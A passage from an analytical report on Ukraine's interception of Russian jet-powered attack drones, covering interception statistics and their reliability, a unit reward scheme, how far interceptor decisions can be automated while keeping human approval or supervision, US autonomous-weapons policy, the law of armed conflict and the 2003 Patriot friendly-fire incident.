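Faster drones also give defenders fewer chances to intercept them. A propeller drone takes about 65 minutes to cross 200 km of defended territory, while a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h takes 24.

The loss of attempts could be enough to explain why the defence stopped a smaller share of jets than of propeller drones in October. Suppose the defence makes a series of independent attempts at each propeller drone, and 11% survive them all. With half as many attempts, each as likely to succeed as before, the share that survives would be the square root of 11%, or 33%. The defence would then stop 67% instead of 89%, which is almost exactly the October figure for jets. The match is partly luck, because each attempt at a jet is also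 less likely to succeed, and because fighters made up for some of the loss. But the calculation shows how much a defence against slow drones depends on repeated attempts.

Fighter aircraft don't have the speed problem. Drapatyi says that F-16s account for 40% of the jet drones shot down, and that MiGs are also involved. Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, also lists French-built Mirages.

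At the late-November pace, 40% would be about 350 kills a week, which is a lot for a small fleet. RUSI had earlier estimated that the F-16s had shot down well over 1,000 attack drones since 2024, a total they would match in about three weeks at that rate. Either the F-16s took on far more of this work in the autumn, or the 40% is too high.

At one missile per kill, 350 kills a week would take about 1,500 missiles a month. Drapatyi acknowledges problems supplying air-to-air missiles for both the F-16s and the MiGs. Ground-based missiles are no easier to find. According to Frontliner, Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine, about twice Lockheed Martin's output of the newest Patriot missiles. Ukrainian crews have learned to use one Patriot missile on a target that used to take two or three, but they still have none to spare for drones.

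Jets hurt the defence even when they fail to get through. Ukraine can build thousands of cheap interceptors a month, but it depends heavily on its allies for fighters and most of their missiles.

### Faster interceptors

Ukrainian engineers had some warning, because Russia introduced its jets slowly. One engineer told The Kyiv Independent in August that his team already had prototypes that were fast enough to engage the jets and cost not much more than existing models. On 14 August Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, announced that jet interceptors capable of 600 km/h were in combat testing. The Alexa Spatium entered service a week later.

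Mass production remained the main obstacle, but the new interceptors did well in early tests. *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) reports successful tests in September. At the end of that month, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, said the interceptors were mostly succeeding against jet drones in field trials, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

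Other units tried different weapons. In *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, Katola (2026) reports an air-defence brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet on 23 November.

It is hard to tell how much the new interceptors contributed to the rise from 55% to about 80%. The October bulletin lists fighters, army aviation, surface-to-air missiles, mobile fire groups, drone operators and electronic warfare, but doesn't give the number of kills for each. If F-16s account for 40% of the kills, all the other defenses combined account for the remaining 60%.

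*Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that General Cherry, a Ukrainian company, credits its Bullet interceptor with downing 1,200 Shaheds in a month. The company also says the Bullet's share among interceptors built to stop Shaheds rose from about 15% in September to 37% in November. If this means a share of kills, all such interceptors together destroyed about 3,300 drones in the month. That would be roughly half of the drones Ukraine was stopping at the late-November pace, down from about 70% in March, which is consistent with fighters shooting down a larger share. But the company doesn't explain what its share figure measures, and it has an interest in reporting high numbers. It has also helped develop a version of the Bullet with an afterburner for use against jets.

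The defence also depends on satellite links that Ukraine doesn't control. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that some units intercept around 80% of jet drones, but that restrictions on American satellite services exposed this dependence. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calculated that the interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, when Starshield, the government version of Starlink, was unreliable (Карп’як, in *ISW проаналізував, як змінився показник ЗСУ з перехоплення реактивних дронів*). The rate usually varies by much more than three points from day to day, so the faults may have had little to do with the drop.

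Russia has also begun to use interceptors against Ukraine's long-range drones. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026) describes a drone with a stated top speed of 300 km/h, which an operator steers by hand until impact. A Russian propaganda channel claims that the drone made four interceptions in four sorties on 16 November, 20 to 30 km from the launch site. The targets flew at about 200 km/h, and Ukraine had largely solved the problem of intercepting drones at that speed by the spring. Four interceptions are also very few compared with the more than 1,000 drones that Russia claimed to have destroyed on each of the nights before and after.

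### What counts as an interception

Both the number of drones launched and the number stopped are uncertain.

Decoys are one reason the rates are misleading. The Ukrainian weekly totals include two decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, and Frontliner puts decoys at 35 to 40% of the drones in large attacks. Butterworth-Hayes quotes an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, another American research group, that 17% of all Shahed-type drones launched in December 2025 hit something. The estimate rises to 28% if decoys are excluded, although the damage is the same. The rates for jets are probably less misleading, because both decoys are propeller-driven.

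The totals also include jammed drones. The March total covers drones that Ukraine "intercepted or suppressed", and the air force's figures for 30 September cover drones "shot down or jammed". If electronic warfare accounted for 10 to 25% of the March successes, Ukraine physically shot down between 68 and 81% of the drones, not 90%. Counting jammed drones makes sense for judging the whole defence, since a drone that loses its way and falls in a field has failed, although a jammed drone can also come down on a house. It makes less sense for judging interceptors.

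Interception rates over short periods can also mislead. NV reported a record on 30 September, when the defence stopped 146 of 174 jet drones (84%) in twelve hours of daylight. Nine days later, NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) reported a slightly lower rate, 82%, as another record. The official rate for all of October was 66%.

The published numbers also disagree with one another:

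- Frontliner counts 8,150 launches in May, about 9% more than The Kyiv Independent.
- Harasym and colleagues write that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. But 70% of the drones stopped in March alone would be about 4,100, so one of these figures must count something different.
- Zelenskyy said in late September that Ukraine shot down an average of 70% of ordinary drones in large attacks. The official figure for October was 89%, and Drapatyi's is at least 95%.
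- The Institute for the Study of War's figures for October are 8 to 11 points higher than the official rate for jets that month.

Some of the differences come from what each source includes. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a blog that adds up the air force's daily posts, lists 2,809 jets in November, of which Ukraine shot down 2,062, or 73%. The General Staff counted 1,126 in one week, which would fit that monthly total only if the other weeks were very quiet. The mismatch is probably because the blog covers night attacks, while many jets fly by day. The blog also contains at least one clear error, since it lists at least 159 missiles launched and at least 194 destroyed.

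The general trend still looks sound. Every source puts the rate for jets between 73 and 80% by late November, well above September's. Differences of two or three points from one week to the next, or between two officials' figures, mean very little.

Russian figures are much less useful. Russia's defence ministry claims to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November but doesn't say how many got through, and Ukraine doesn't publish its launches, so outsiders can't calculate an interception rate. Culverwell (2026), in *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night*, reports fires across industrial towns on a night when the ministry claimed to have destroyed 1,017 drones.

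### Deaths and power cuts

Drone attacks can do a great deal of damage even when most of the drones are intercepted. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 drones and close to 20% of them hit, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025). In October 2026, it launched 6,473 and Ukraine failed to destroy 1,614, or 25%. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a drone that isn't destroyed may still miss. Launches rose by about a fifth, while civilian deaths rose by 95%, according to United Nations figures that Fenbert cites. h.ua reports that 534 civilians were killed in October 2026, including 16 children.

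Drones did not cause all of these deaths. Russia also used eight missiles and more than 1,600 aerial bombs in the last full week of November alone, and Ukraine has great difficulty stopping ballistic missiles. The death toll therefore doesn't measure how well interceptors work, but it does show that interception rates are no substitute for measuring harm.

Fenbert describes a Russian winter campaign against energy sites, and Owl Insight lists energy first among the targets of the November attacks. On the evening of 21 November, a Ukrainian news agency reported that the country was stopping 95 to 99% of ordinary attack drones (УНН's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* (2026)). About two hours earlier, it had announced scheduled power cuts in several regions for the next day. Power cuts can continue even at that interception rate because a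 few hits can shut down a power station, and repairs take longer than the gap between attacks.

### Points for shooting down jets

On 4 December Ukraine's defence ministry raised the reward for shooting down jet-powered drones. Short-range air-defence units now earn five times as many points for a Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for a propeller-driven Shahed, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026). Units send in video of each hit and, once officials have verified it, can spend the points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online store called Brave1 Market. The store took orders worth $1 billion in its first year and delivered about 500,000 items to more than 400 units. The ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points.

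The scheme gives crews a reward per kill, much like the rewards in the learning experiments, regardless of where the drone was heading. A crew that guards a hospital all winter and sees no drones earns nothing. Jamming is probably harder to prove on video than a collision, so the scheme may favour interceptors even where jamming would work just as well.

Because a jet drone earns five times as many points as a propeller drone, a unit that only wanted points should attack the jet whenever its chance of hitting it is more than a fifth of its chance of hitting the propeller drone. The jet-powered Geran-4 carries a warhead about the same size as the older Geran-2's, so the difference in points doesn't reflect five times the damage.

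There are still good reasons for a large bonus. Stopping jets takes more attempts and more expensive interceptors, and the points help pay for them. Other crews usually stop the propeller drones, so an extra attempt at a jet probably prevents more damage than an extra attempt at a propeller drone. The ministry has changed rewards for other targets before and can quickly change this one when Russia changes its drones. Units can also choose the equipment that suits them.

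The points scheme could make coordination harder. When two crews can reach the same jet, the defence does best if the better-placed crew attacks it and the other waits for the next one. If only the crew with the video gets the points, both have a reason to launch. Sharing the points among all the crews in a sector would remove that reason, but idle crews would then score too, as in team training.

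## Why speed and numbers push decisions to machines

Flying interceptors by hand works well against slow drones, but jet-powered drones leave pilots less time to intercept them, and a large raid can outnumber the pilots. Engineers are therefore handing parts of the job to software, and some parts need more automation than others. An interceptor that steers itself into a target chosen by a soldier is very different from one that picks its own targets, though people call both autonomous.

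### Five decisions and three degrees of control

Software can take over five decisions: flying the interceptor, locking its camera onto the target, choosing the target, switching targets in flight, and authorising the engagement. A person can have one of three roles in each decision.

| Decision | Human approval | Human supervision | No human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | A pilot steers, or accepts each course | Software steers, and a pilot can take over | Software steers |
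| Locking on | A person confirms the object on camera | Software locks on, and a person can break the lock | Software locks on |
| Choosing the target | A person picks it or accepts a suggestion | Software picks it, and a person can change it | Software picks it |
| Switching targets | A person accepts each switch | Software switches, and a person can reverse it | Software switches |
| Authorising | No attack until a person agrees | The attack goes ahead unless a person stops it | Nobody can stop the attack |

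Used on their own, the terms human approval and human supervision refer to the last row.

A system can automate some decisions more than others, so a single figure for how automated it is can mislead. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* reports that in Ukraine's June trial of a 95% automated interceptor, the remaining 5% included choosing the target and giving the command to engage. Those two decisions matter most if the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft. The degree of control can also be adjustable. Butterworth-Hayes's survey of interceptors lists the Besomar, a Ukrainian drone with a shotgun that can fire either manually or automatically.

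Andrii Hrytseniuk runs Brave1, a state-backed agency that funds Ukrainian defence companies. He told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*, that Ukraine sometimes keeps a human "in the loop" to give approval, but mostly "on the loop", where a person can arm, disarm or cancel. He said interceptors hit Shaheds much more often with a human on the loop because they don't have to wait for a decision.

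Hrytseniuk's claim is hard to reconcile with the June trial, where nothing happened until the operator clicked, or with all the crews who fly by hand. He may have meant the stage after a person has committed the interceptor. His claim is plausible, but hard to check because he gave no hit rates for the two arrangements.

### Seconds for gunners, minutes for interceptor crews

Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola's *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026). UNN's *Реактивные БПЛА рф делают мобильные группы ПВО Украины малоэффективными* (2026) attributes the figure to The Times.

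Mobile fire groups are mainly machine-gun teams, so this is how long they have to deal with a drone passing close by. Speed alone can't explain such a large drop. A drone at 600 km/h crosses the same stretch of sky 3.2 times as fast as one at 185 km/h, which would cut a minute to about 19 seconds. Low flight may account for much of the rest. One air-defence team told the Kyiv Independent that it has five or six seconds to find, target and destroy drones at lower altitudes.

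A gunner with only six seconds can hardly ask for permission and may not have time to aim. Ukraine has begun to install machine-gun turrets that use artificial intelligence to aim (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid*).

Interceptor crews have more time. A jet flying at 600 km/h that radar first detects 35 km away takes three and a half minutes to arrive. The severe time pressure comes in the last few hundred metres. The Bullet interceptor flies at up to 309 km/h and can recognise a target from up to 600 metres away, according to Butterworth-Hayes. At top speed, it would close that distance in about 17 seconds if it were chasing a 185 km/h Shahed from behind, and in 2.4 seconds if it met a 600 km/h jet head-on.

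A pilot has to notice the target, judge its path and correct the interceptor's course in the time available, using slightly delayed video. Six companies are working on systems for head-on interception, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) also gives reaction time as a reason for automating interceptors.

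This is a strong argument for automating lock-on and the final approach, but a much weaker one for automating authorisation, because a person can give that while the interceptor is still on its way.

### Too few pilots

Training interceptor pilots takes time. One trainee told LB.ua that he had been a machine gunner in a mobile fire group, taught himself to fly FPV drones and flew them for quite a long time before moving on to interceptors. He thinks every interceptor pilot needs that grounding. Pilots also need ground control stations. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A record 33,000 enemy UAVs were destroyed by interceptor drones in March* describes a government meeting that had training and a shortage of these stations on its agenda.

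Automation can reduce the number of pilots needed and make them easier to find. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that automated navigation raised the success rate of strike drones from 10–20% to around 70–80% and let less skilled operators use them. Units often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Interceptors may gain less because they have to hit a small moving aircraft or explode right beside it, while the strike drones only had to come down within a reasonable distance of a ground target.

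Despite the shortage, the force had grown by the spring. Interceptors destroyed 33,000 drones of all kinds in March, twice February's total. Pilots can now control interceptors from anywhere in the world, Hrytseniuk told Altman, so a pilot whose own region is quiet could help defend another.

### Jammed links

A remote pilot needs one radio link to receive video and another to send commands. According to Euromaidan Press, Russian manufacturers have begun fitting attack drones with jammers to defeat cheap interceptors. The jamming gets stronger as the interceptor approaches, so the pilot is most likely to lose the video in the last few seconds.

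Attack drones cope with jamming more easily than interceptors do. Ukrainska Pravda reports that about 30% of Russia's attack drones had remote control in May, and that Ukrainian jammers often broke their links, but the drones could continue towards their targets using backup navigation. This works for fixed targets such as power stations, but an interceptor that loses its link has to find a moving target by itself. The Bagnet, an interceptor in Butterworth-Hayes's survey, does this with cameras and onboard software, without GPS or radio.

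Jamming can also prevent a supervisor from cancelling an attack, so designers have to decide in advance what an interceptor should do when it loses contact. If it breaks off, the enemy can defeat it just by jamming the link. If it continues, nobody can supervise or stop it for the rest of the flight. A reasonable compromise might be to let the interceptor continue only against the target that a person approved before the link failed, and to make it break off if it can't find that target.

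### Plans that no person could compute

A person could not compare even a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁶⁴ ways to assign 40 interceptors to 40 attackers, but software can make the assignments in well under a second.

This is a good reason to let software propose the assignments. The software need not also carry them out without approval, since a commander can accept a whole plan in a few seconds without having worked it out. Changes in flight are harder to handle this way. Planning software that reacts to every miss and new radar track may change the plan several times a minute, and a commander who has to accept every change will soon be approving plans that are out of date.

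Even without coordinating, 40 drones on stored routes give the defence 40 targets to divide up.

### Forty attackers in three minutes

Suppose 40 attackers appear at regular intervals over three minutes and a person must approve each engagement. If each approval takes 15 seconds, one operator can complete 12 in three minutes and would need ten minutes for all 40. The defence therefore needs at least four operators to keep up.

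Flying the interceptors takes far more people. If each interception occupies a pilot for six minutes, the first pilot is still busy when the last attacker appears, so the defence needs 40 pilots at once. With crews of three or four, that makes 120 to 160 people.

| What a person does for each attacker | Time per attacker | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the engagement | 15 seconds | 4 |
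| Flies only the final approach | 30 seconds | 7 |
| Approves after a closer look at the data | 60 seconds | 14 |
| Flies the whole interception | 6 minutes | 40 |

Automating all of the flight except the final approach cuts the number of pilots needed from 40 to seven. If the final approach is automated too, no pilots are needed. Automating the approvals then reduces the staff needed by only four more, so the shortage of staff is mainly a reason to automate flying.

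Waiting for approval also lets attackers get closer before interceptors reach them, a significant but usually tolerable loss of distance. Suppose radar detects 600 km/h jets 35 km from the asset, and interceptors based at the asset take 30 seconds to launch and fly at 340 km/h. If approval takes 15 seconds, an interceptor meets a jet flying straight at the asset about 10 km out. Without the approval step, they would meet 0.9 km farther out.

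The delay is much longer if all 40 jets appear together. Each of the four operators then has a queue of ten, and the last approval comes after two and a half minutes. When the interceptor for the last jet launches, the jet is 5 km from the asset, and the interceptor reaches it only 1.8 km out. The defence would need ten operators to approve every engagement within a minute. An attack planner who knew how the approvals worked could time a raid to create such a queue.

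Over a full day, the work of approving engagements is light. Hrytseniuk told Altman in May that Russia had launched more than 1,300 Shaheds in 24 hours. At 15 seconds each, one person could approve engagements against 1,300 drones in about five and a half hours. Even during the heaviest attacks, the difficulty therefore comes from short peaks over particular places and from second attempts, rather than from the total number of drones.

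### What automated interceptors have done

Most of the automation in use so far handles flying and locking on. In Butterworth-Hayes's survey, which mostly repeats what manufacturers say, the Ukrainian Zerov-8 finds the target on camera and tracks it while the pilot chooses the direction of approach. The Latvian Blaze interceptor detects the target, locks on and, once an operator confirms, attacks. Pilots fly a third interceptor, the TAF I-10, by hand.

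The June trial is better evidence than a product description because it took place in combat. But the defence ministry that announced the result also supports the developer through Brave1, and its account doesn't give the number of attempts. The account describes one interceptor and one target, so it provides no evidence about how several interceptors would divide the targets in a raid.

Brave1 reportedly said in March 2026 that it was also developing swarms of interceptors. In an interview with dev.ua (2026), Hrytseniuk had already called autonomous technologies an important task for the year. But according to LB.ua, when he listed the agency's work on interceptors against jets in September, he named three ways to make them faster and a set of systems for head-on attack. None of these requires a swarm. The agency may have a separate swarm programme, but faster interceptors seem to have been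 the more urgent need.

The clearest public example of full automation is a live test in Utah, where five of Fortem Technologies' interceptors caught five incoming drones with no human involvement, according to the company's *Fortem’s AI-powered SkyDome® Neutralizes Drone Swarm With Zero Collateral Damage* (2026). A single software system planned and sequenced the interceptions and kept the interceptors out of one another's way. Fortem believes it was the first test of its kind.

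The result is impressive because the software handled all five decisions for several real aircraft at once. But as TechBuzz News (2026) notes, this is the company's own account of a test at its own range. The incoming drones flew pre-programmed missions, which is less of a weakness than it sounds because most Shaheds do too. Fortem doesn't say how fast the drones flew or how far away the system detected them, and it mentions no decoys, jamming or friendly aircraft.

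The test also had one interceptor for each attacker, so the software never had to decide which drone to leave. Fortem reports no misses, so the test doesn't show whether one interceptor would take over another's target after a miss. Five catches are also a small sample, since a system that caught each drone 55% of the time would still catch all five in about one of 20 tests.

Fortem says the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had chosen the same interceptor a month earlier as the first purchase in a fast-track programme. Wartime units may be slower to trust this kind of technology. An episode of the podcast The Vertical Space on swarming describes many of the underlying technologies as still "brittle or half baked in practice", and says the battlefield often favours familiar tools over more advanced but unproven ones.

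### Ways to keep people in the decision

Piloted interceptors helped Ukraine stop 90% or more of Russia's drones in the spring. Any argument that defence against drones requires autonomy has to account for that success. The obvious explanation is that most of those drones were slow, which limits the argument to jet-powered drones. Faster interceptors or more fighters might help against those as much as automation would.

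Better radar coverage can also give defenders more time. A 600 km/h jet detected 100 km away takes ten minutes to arrive, compared with three and a half from 35 km. One operator can make 26 more approvals in the extra six and a half minutes. Jets are fairly easy to detect because they are large and their engines are hot, according to a Ukrainian colonel quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*. He says the Geran-3, an early jet model, takes 35 minutes to fly from the Belarusian border to Kyiv.

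Jet drones also burn a lot of fuel at full speed. In May a specialist at a Ukrainian foundation told Ukrainska Pravda that on long flights they slow to about the speed of an ordinary Shahed, and that interceptors can then catch them. This may no longer be true, since Livingstone gives the Geran-4 a cruising speed of 350 to 500 km/h. Radar gives defenders less extra time near the front, where flights last only a few minutes and Russia can strike the radars. It also can't lengthen the last 2.4 seconds of a head-on interception.

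More crews are another option. Ukraine already had about a thousand interceptor crews in 2026, so it might be able to find 40 pilots for one raid, particularly if some can fly from another city. Keeping 40 ready around every city all night would be far more expensive. Remote pilots also depend on the radio links that Russia is trying to jam.

Finally, one approval can cover several engagements. A commander could look at 40 tracks arriving together from the Russian border and approve attacks on all of them at once. This is still human approval as long as someone has checked that every track is hostile. It may also be better informed than 40 hurried, separate approvals, because the pattern of the raid helps identify which tracks belong to it.

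Approving a zone in advance leaves more of the decision to software. A commander might allow interceptors to attack anything that flies into an area faster than 400 km/h during the next ten minutes. Software then decides which aircraft meet that description, and nobody examines the individual targets. Because the commander has approved only a rule, this is human supervision at most, even if people call it approval.

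Such a rule can be safe if the zone is small, the period is short and nothing friendly can enter. The last condition is hard to meet over Ukraine, where F-16s and MiGs hunt the same jet drones and Ukraine's own jet interceptors fly among them. Any of these friendly aircraft could match a rule based on speed. Commanders would have to keep them out of the zone or give the software a reliable way to recognise them.

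### When supervision is real

Under human supervision, the interceptors don't have to wait for approval, and a person can still step in to prevent a mistake. But the supervisor needs as much time to judge a target as an operator who approves it. In the raid of 40 attackers, one supervisor who spends 15 seconds on each target can check 12 of them, and the other 28 engagements go ahead unexamined. Checking all 40 takes four people, the same number as approving them.

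Supervision therefore saves staff only if some engagements go unchecked. When nobody has time to check a target, a system that needs human approval doesn't attack and may let a drone through, while a supervised system attacks and may hit a friendly aircraft. Which mistake is worse depends on what else is flying. Letting a drone through is probably worse over a power station at night with the airspace closed, but hitting a friendly aircraft is clearly worse near an airport in a country at peace.

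A supervisor needs both time and grounds to disagree with the machine. If the screen shows just a red dot labeled "hostile", the only sensible choices are to trust all the labels or none. A raw radar track, a camera picture or a list of friendly flights would give the supervisor independent evidence.

Why the software classified a target as hostile often matters more than why it chose that target over another. An explicit planner can show both reasons. It might report that interceptor 7 switched targets because interceptor 3 missed and no other interceptor could arrive in time. A neural network that turns positions directly into assignments gives no such reason, so a supervisor can easily mistake an odd but good choice for an error, or the reverse.

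A human supervisor also needs enough time to cancel an attack. If software locks onto the wrong aircraft 2.4 seconds before a collision, the supervisor has to notice the mistake, decide and send a command within that time, over a link that may be jammed. The supervisor can rarely cancel in time at that stage, but has a much better chance in the minute or two while the interceptor is flying out.

Armies could measure how well supervision works by secretly adding friendly aircraft to the target list during exercises and counting how many of those attacks the supervisors stop. If supervisors under realistic pressure stopped only one in five, it would be hard to call the arrangement human control. The same test would be useful for systems that require human approval, because an operator who clicks yes 40 times in a row may not be examining the targets either.

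The case for automating authorisation is strongest where a delay of a few seconds means a hit and nothing friendly is nearby. Good software may also identify aircraft more reliably than a tired operator. But operators' mistakes tend to be isolated, each sending one interceptor after the wrong aircraft, while software that misreads a whole class of aircraft could send 40 at once. An enemy who discovered such a fault could also trigger it deliberately.

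### Which steps the pressure reaches

When radar detects an attack drone a few minutes away, people can still approve the target while software handles nearly everything else. An operator has to identify a Geran detected 35 km away only once, because its identity doesn't change as it approaches. But the best interceptor to send after it may change every few seconds as other interceptors hit, miss or run low on battery. If operators approve a list of hostile aircraft, software can switch interceptors freely among the aircraft on that list, and only a new aircraft requires another approval. In the example, operators give 40 approvals however often the plan changes.

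The pressure to automate is therefore very strong for lock-on and the final approach, because people are too slow, and strong for the rest of the flight, because there are too few people. Software also has a clear advantage in assigning and reassigning interceptors, at least in large raids. Authorisation takes people much less time, and extra operators or earlier detection can usually provide that time.

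That could change if raids grow. Four hundred attackers in three minutes would require 34 operators, and an army might prefer to assign them elsewhere. Near the front, individual approval is already impossible in some cases. A gun turret with six seconds to fire must act on an order that someone gave earlier, and so must an interceptor whose link has failed. A person can still decide where and when such an order applies, but must do so before knowing which aircraft will arrive.

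## Rules, mistakes and the line between defence and attack

Armed forces have let weapons fire on their own for more than forty years, as long as they were used for defence. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20 mm gun with its own radar. In automatic mode the gun searches for incoming missiles, chooses one, aims and fires, though a sailor can switch it off. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers the last 1.5 km to the ship in five seconds, which is too little time for a person to approve each burst. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, uses missiles to defend at longer range. Its crew decides how much to automate. In the most automated mode, Aegis launches at any tracked object that meets conditions the crew set beforehand.

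Navies found this fairly easy to accept, probably because the targets are missiles and aircraft, few bystanders are near a warship at sea, and the gun is fixed to the ship. Accidents still happened. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff from the battleship USS Missouri, and some rounds hit Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target.

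An interceptor swarm also attacks machines and has little time to act, at least in the last seconds. But the interceptors fly kilometres from the operator, often over people's homes.

### The American rule for supervised defences

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* sets American policy. The department issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, but normally requires senior officials to review a weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it.

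The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't have to mean that a person approves each shot. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise every engagement, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong.

Defensive systems face looser rules. The earlier version of the US Department of Defense's policy allowed human-supervised systems to select and engage targets other than people for local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This covered "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms", and Phalanx fits the second category almost exactly.

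The 2023 version keeps the wording on time-critical or saturation attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It exempts supervised systems from the senior review if they attack equipment ("materiel") to defend installations and their personnel. The exemption also covers "onboard and/or networked defense" of platforms with people on board, and the defence of deployed drones and robotic vehicles.

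Neither version was written with interceptor swarms in mind. The table gives one reading of how each would apply to a supervised swarm that attacks only drones.

| Task of the swarm | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Guard an occupied air base | Probably fits | Fits |
| Fly from one ship to protect another | Doesn't fit | Probably fits |
| Escort a column of robotic vehicles | Doesn't fit | Fits |
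| Guard an unstaffed substation | Doesn't fit | Doubtful |
| Patrol a border region for any attack drone | Doesn't fit | Probably doesn't fit |

The older wording describes where the weapon is, while the newer wording is mostly about what it protects. A swarm that flies 10 km out from an air base to meet an attack is still defending the base. The newer wording is harder to apply to a swarm that roams a region with no particular asset to protect. The Pentagon could still use such a swarm, but only after the senior review.

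Jamming could also take a swarm outside the exemption, since nobody can supervise an interceptor that has lost its link. The 2012 text had a sensible rule for a related case, uncrewed weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. If such a weapon loses its link, it must not select new targets itself. Under that rule, an interceptor could keep chasing a Geran that an operator had approved but could not look for another target.

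The rule covers "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. A commander who approves a list of 40 hostile tracks has arguably selected such a group, even if software then decides which interceptor pursues which target. The interceptors might therefore count as semi-autonomous and need no exemption, but a change of setting could make them fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

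This wording may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to a Washington Post article cited in Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Congress may also legislate. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill with uncertain prospects and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

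### Uncrewed targets and the people below

The law of armed conflict binds defenders as well as attackers, because its main treaty on the conduct of hostilities defines attacks to include violence in defence. Three of the law's rules matter most for interceptors.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives. A Shahed drone in flight is clearly one, and destroying it kills nobody on board. The difficulty is being sure that the object is a Shahed. Civil drones and airliners are civilian objects, and the harm from hitting one by mistake could range from the price of a delivery drone to hundreds of deaths on an airliner. The rule doesn't protect a defender's own military aircraft, so shooting one down by accident, though disastrous, is not usually a breach of distinction.

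The rule on precautions requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks what this duty requires when a machine selects the target. For interceptors, the answer depends largely on what is feasible. A gunner with six seconds can check very little, but an operator with three minutes, a radar track and a list of friendly flights can check a good deal. An army that chose not to buy identification equipment has a weak excuse if it then says verification wasn't feasible.

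Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a drone is crossing a suburb on its way to a power station, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping it. The defender can attack over the suburb and try again beyond it if the first attempt fails, or wait and make one attempt over open fields. Attacking early raises the chance of saving the station from 80% to 96%, but there is an 80% chance that the wreck falls on the suburb. The early attempt may be justified if the warhead usually explodes in the air, but waiting looks better if it usually falls intact.

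Planning software that already accounts for the damage each attacker would do could also subtract the harm expected from debris at each possible interception point. A pilot in a hurry can't calculate this.

Interceptors that miss add to the danger. If stopping one drone takes two or three interceptors, one or two will come down without hitting anything, possibly still carrying explosives. Nets and parachutes reduce this risk, as does a device that disarms the warhead after a miss. Shells from guns fired over a city pose the same problem, so interceptors aren't necessarily worse than what they replace.

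### The Patriot accidents of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery.

The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq might have had. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The board thought the aircraft's transponder had probably failed without the crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of challenge.

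The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The computer labelled a track as a missile coming towards them, and nothing on the screen contradicted the label. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They fired, and the board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

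The crew launched the missile themselves, so strictly this was a case of human approval. That makes the incident more worrying for supervised systems, because a person who was only watching would have seen the same screen and had even less reason to intervene.

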